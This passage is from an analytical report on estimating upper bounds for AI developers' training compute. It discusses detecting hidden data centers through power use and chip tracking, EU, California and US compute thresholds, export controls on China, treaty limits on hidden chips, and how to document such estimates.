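For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because inspectors have more hardware to find. The estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always notices the chips.

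Parshall's analysis covers only the US grid and assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings. It leaves out power that sites generate off the grid, which is a serious gap because grid records alone would have missed Colossus 2 while it ran entirely on turbines.

Some other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW. Each would look much like an AI data center in hourly records of power use.

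### Should verification follow the chips or the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking AI chips from the factory onward instead of looking for data centers. They are partly responding to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which covers ways to detect both unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training. They cite it for the idea that power use could reveal secret sites.

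They doubt that power use would reveal secret facilities, because developers can divide a training run among many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret site. More efficient chips will make the same computing power even harder to detect.

They also argue that inspectors would waste time on buildings without AI chips, and that some of these buildings house classified government networks. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use when they wrote, but its share has grown since, which weakens this argument. Their case for starting at the factory is stronger, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips.

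Parshall's results seem to contradict the claim about power because the two analyses assume different opponents. Parshall considers a government searching its own grid for private offenders. If a utility can find a load of 26 kW, it should have little trouble with 6 MW, which is more than 200 times as large. Scher and Thiergart worry about a government that is breaking an agreement itself, and other countries couldn't rely on that government's meter readings.

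Tracking chips from the factory can't account for the tens of millions that companies have already bought. Factory records also don't show where the chips smuggled into China are now. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that chip tracking would still work if an agreement applied to much smaller clusters, and that searches for hidden sites would fail before it did. But a tracking system would have to start by locating existing chips, through declarations and searches of buildings.

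In practice, the proposals differ mostly in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and expect chips to be the more reliable guide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for undeclared clusters through inspections, satellite images, public information, and records from companies that supply data center equipment other than chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing special verification hardware in data centers and setting up a jointly verified facility that could check results without exposing secrets.

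An outsider who is only calculating a ceiling can compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number its known sites could hold. If the company has bought far more, the extra chips must be in storage, with a new owner or in unlisted buildings. Until the outsider knows which, the ceiling based on purchases is safer.

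## What decisions can a ceiling support?

A ceiling can rule out training runs that would need more compute than it allows, but it cannot show that a run took place. A developer whose chips could have performed 10^28 FLOP in a year may have trained a model that large, a much smaller one or none at all. Ceilings are therefore useful for decisions that depend on a training run of a given size being impossible.

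| Decision | What it depends on | Can a ceiling settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a small developer of a legal duty | The developer could not have crossed the threshold | Yes |
| Accusing a developer of crossing a threshold | The developer did cross it | No |
| Ruling out a run above a given size by a given date | No developer will have enough chips | Yes, for about a year ahead |
| Predicting the size of the next run | How the developer will use its chips | No |
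| Judging export controls | How many chips the country would have had without them | Partly |
| Choosing a limit for a treaty | Hidden chips could not exceed the limit | Yes, if the bound on hidden chips is sound |
| Ruling out a dangerous capability | The least compute that the capability needs | No, because nobody knows that minimum |

Even a "yes" is only as reliable as the chip count. An analyst who uses the top of a 90% interval still has about a 5% chance of undercounting the chips, which would happen about once across twenty developers. An undercount would lead to a wrong decision only if the developer had also come close to its ceiling, which is rare.

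### The legal thresholds and their status

The 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, which would have given the government official data for calculating ceilings. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines such a cluster as machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

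The two thresholds didn't match. At 35% utilization, a cluster of exactly 10^20 operations per second could perform 3×10^26 operations in 100 days. A cluster a third of that size, too small to be reportable, could therefore carry out a reportable run in the same time. DatacenterDynamics noted that the order didn't specify a number format, so the cluster threshold could mean anything from about 25,000 H100s (at the 8-bit rating with sparsity) to 101,000 (at the 16-bit rating without it). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

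The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act* timeline), but the threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can change it through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it hadn't committed to an update.

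Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before its main pretraining run begins, because developers allocate chips in advance. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

California's SB 53 sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*). The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The heaviest duties, such as publishing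 a safety framework, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and the former US order both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. A ceiling doesn't fill this gap, because it can only expose a reported figure that is too high, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report one that is too low.

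### How few chips it takes to cross a threshold

With the usual assumptions of 100 days, 35% utilization and 8-bit numbers, one H100 can perform about 6×10^21 FLOP. The number of chips needed to reach the EU's threshold is therefore:

10^25 / (6×10^21) ≈ 1,700

The next table does the same for the other thresholds, including 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose. The cost is based on $2 per H100e-hour, about what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. The last column assumes every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed all year.

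| Threshold | Rule | H100e for a 100-day run | Rental cost | Largest fleet that can't reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose model | 17 | $80,000 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 1,700 | $8 million | 160 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California (and the revoked US order) | 17,000 | $80 million | 1,600 |

A ceiling cannot rule out a training run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by any leading developer, because their fleets are far too large. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet could have performed 10^25 FLOP in 2.3 hours and 10^26 in 23 hours. SpaceXAI, with the smallest fleet of the five leading developers, would have needed less than 3% of its chips for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

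For a company in the middle, the answer can depend on the assumed training time and chip count. DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips, or roughly 8,000 H100e, could perform 4.8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. In 210 days they could pass California's too, and DeepSeek may have other chips.

A 100-day ceiling is also too short for deciding whether a rule applies, because both laws add up compute from several stages of a model's development. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that starts from existing parameters must even include the compute that trained them. The total can then include work on another company's chips, which a count of the developer's own chips would miss. (Separate rules determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it.)

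Cloud companies could apply the same calculation to individual customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 1.4 million H100-hours at full 8-bit speed, so a customer that has used fewer can't have reached it on that company's chips alone, but could have by renting from several companies.

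By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule based on the size of a developer's chip fleet would meet all three criteria fairly well. But it would also cover companies that have many chips and train no large models, and regulators would have to decide whether rented chips count toward the owner's fleet or the user's.

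### What ceilings reveal about export controls

US chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power. An estimated ceiling on that power isn't enough to judge the controls, because their effect is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them.

Part of that difference is easy to estimate. Smuggled chips make up about 1.1 million of the 3.5 million H100e that China may have at the end of 2026, so perfect enforcement would have lowered the national ceiling by about a third, unless Chinese buyers had found replacements. It is much harder to estimate how many chips they would have bought without controls. McGuire's calculation for the H200 avoids this problem by estimating how much one decision would add to China's supply.

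A low ceiling isn't proof that US policy worked, since Beijing itself has kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The national count also leaves out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, so it understates the compute available to them. Ansari observes that the export controls depend on someone being able to detect diversion, verify who uses a chip after its sale, and keep restricted companies from renting equivalent chips in the cloud, though the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

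The controls have not made large runs impossible. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 17,000 H100e, or half a percent of China's estimated stock, although the chips would need to be compatible and held by one company. The controls have more effect on how many such runs Chinese companies can carry out, how many experiments they can do first and how many users they can serve.

### Forecasting the largest run

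A ceiling works well for ruling out very large training runs in the near future. Suppose OpenAI has 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, the rough estimate used earlier. Running at full 8-bit speed for a year, these chips would perform 3×10^29 FLOP. OpenAI therefore couldn't train a model with 10^30 FLOP in 2027 unless it got far more chips.

Smaller training runs are harder to rule out. At 35% utilization, a 10^29 FLOP run lasting 100 days would need 17 million H100e. If OpenAI's fleet triples each year, it will reach that size in early 2028. But doing the same computation over 260 days at 38% utilization would need only about 6 million H100e, which OpenAI could have in early 2027. That run could then finish before the end of 2027.

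The two scenarios differ by a factor of almost three in the number of chips but by only about half a year in the date when the run ends. Rapid growth makes forecasts of dates less sensitive to errors than forecasts of sizes. If a fleet triples each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of k moves the date by:

ln k / ln 3 years

A factor of two moves it by about seven and a half months, and a factor of ten, the typical headroom of known runs, moves it by about two years.

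These forecasts are most reliable for about a year ahead, because most of the data centers that will open in that time are already under construction. Forecasts for later dates depend on whether companies keep buying chips at the same pace.

Limits on total capacity can also improve forecasts of how many large models there will be. Epoch AI projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP in three scenarios, then added up the power all the training runs would need. In the middle and high scenarios, the total for 2030 was unreasonably large, so Epoch AI reduced its assumed investment. The final projections were 61, 235 and 528 models by 2030, with about 30 by the start of 2027 in the middle scenario. A regulator that keeps its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would soon have many more models to oversee.

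### How much hidden capacity can a treaty tolerate?

States that agree to limit training runs can use the formula in reverse. They choose the largest run they are willing to risk and calculate how many unregistered chips could carry it out:

N = limit / (F × U × T)

The next table uses Parshall's assumptions of 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and two years without interruption. One draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so the last column shows how many such clusters a violator would have to combine.

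| Limit on a training run | H100s that could reach it | Clusters of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 200 | 13 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,000 | 125 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20,000 | 1,250 |

The limit has to cover a violator's hidden chips in total, because training methods that need little communication can combine small clusters. Thirteen clusters would be much easier to acquire and conceal than 1,250. The length of a training run matters as much as the number of chips. If a treaty slowed progress in hardware and methods, violators would have less reason to stop after two years, and a four-year run would need half as many chips as a two-year run.

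Chip records are currently too incomplete to verify a strict limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound on hidden capacity was about a million H100e. In two years, that many chips could perform 5×10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The true number of hidden chips is probably much lower, and combining them would be difficult. Still, states that adopted a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP today would need inspections and intelligence as well as chip counts to verify it.

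Ansari finds that most treaty proposals depend on technology that isn't ready, such as chips that securely record how many operations they perform. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years. A treaty that began before then would need a higher limit or many more inspections.

### Does raw compute still matter?

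All these uses assume that limiting computation also limits what a model can do, but that link is weakening as training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 4×10^23 in late 2026, which about 60 H100s could perform in 100 days. Epoch AI's interval of twofold to sixfold improvement per year implies a three-year reduction of between 8-fold and more than 200-fold.

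Mixture-of-experts designs such as Kimi K3's save compute too. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The Commission doesn't require them to count the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can gain abilities that its total doesn't reflect.

As methods improve, a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help build a weapon, would have to keep lowering its compute threshold. The EU, however, is trying to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold has to rise as those models improve. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

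One defense of ceilings is that total capacity matters more than the largest run. Better methods come from experiments, which also need chips. At the three developers that Denain and Wu compared, final runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending, so a cheap final run may depend on a large research budget. Capacity also limits how many models a developer can train at once and how many copies it can run afterward.

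For OpenAI and xAI, total computing capacity was a better guide to progress than the largest training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, while the company's research budget grew. xAI used a larger run for Grok 4, on a much smaller fleet, and gained no clear lead. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and talent, data and research priorities could explain them equally well.

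The argument is less convincing for companies that copy the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI had spent on research compute in 2024. Followers can skip much of the exploration, although these companies' data don't show how much that saves. A company can also use a large chip fleet badly, as xAI's reported 11% utilization suggests.

Total capacity is a reasonable guide to which developers can advance the frontier and how widely they can use the results. It doesn't limit what a follower can learn from their work. For inference, analysts should measure memory as well as arithmetic throughput.

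### What a published ceiling should state

The Commission asks developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties when they estimate a model's compute. Outsiders have more reason to do so, because each of their choices can change the result substantially. The table shows what to state, using the ceiling of 1.0×10^28 FLOP for OpenAI as an example. The last column gives the ceiling after changing only the item in that row.

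| What to state | OpenAI example | A different choice and its result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | End of 2025 | End of 2024: 2.3×10^27 |
| Chips counted | 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI could use | Adding those Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models: 1.3×10^28 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit: 5×10^27 |
| Utilization | 35%, including lost time | 20%: 6×10^27 |
| Run length | 100 days | 260 days: 2.7×10^28 |
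| Sites included | All, working as one machine | Largest site only: 2.2×10^27 |
| Inference | Stops during the run | Continues: 5.4×10^27 |

The entry for inference should also cover the effect on research. In this example, OpenAI would have to stop its experiments as well as turn away its customers. Readers who miss this will mistake the ceiling for a forecast.

The analyst should give an interval for the chip count and explain which assumptions are deliberately generous. The 90% interval for OpenAI's chips, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, gives 0.7 to 1.3×10^28 FLOP before accounting for uncertainty about the run itself. The Commission asks developers for two significant figures, but one significant figure is enough for an outsider's ceiling.

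Analysts should also keep earlier versions available and explain revisions. Anyone who based a ceiling on an older figure, such as Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, can then correct the ceiling.
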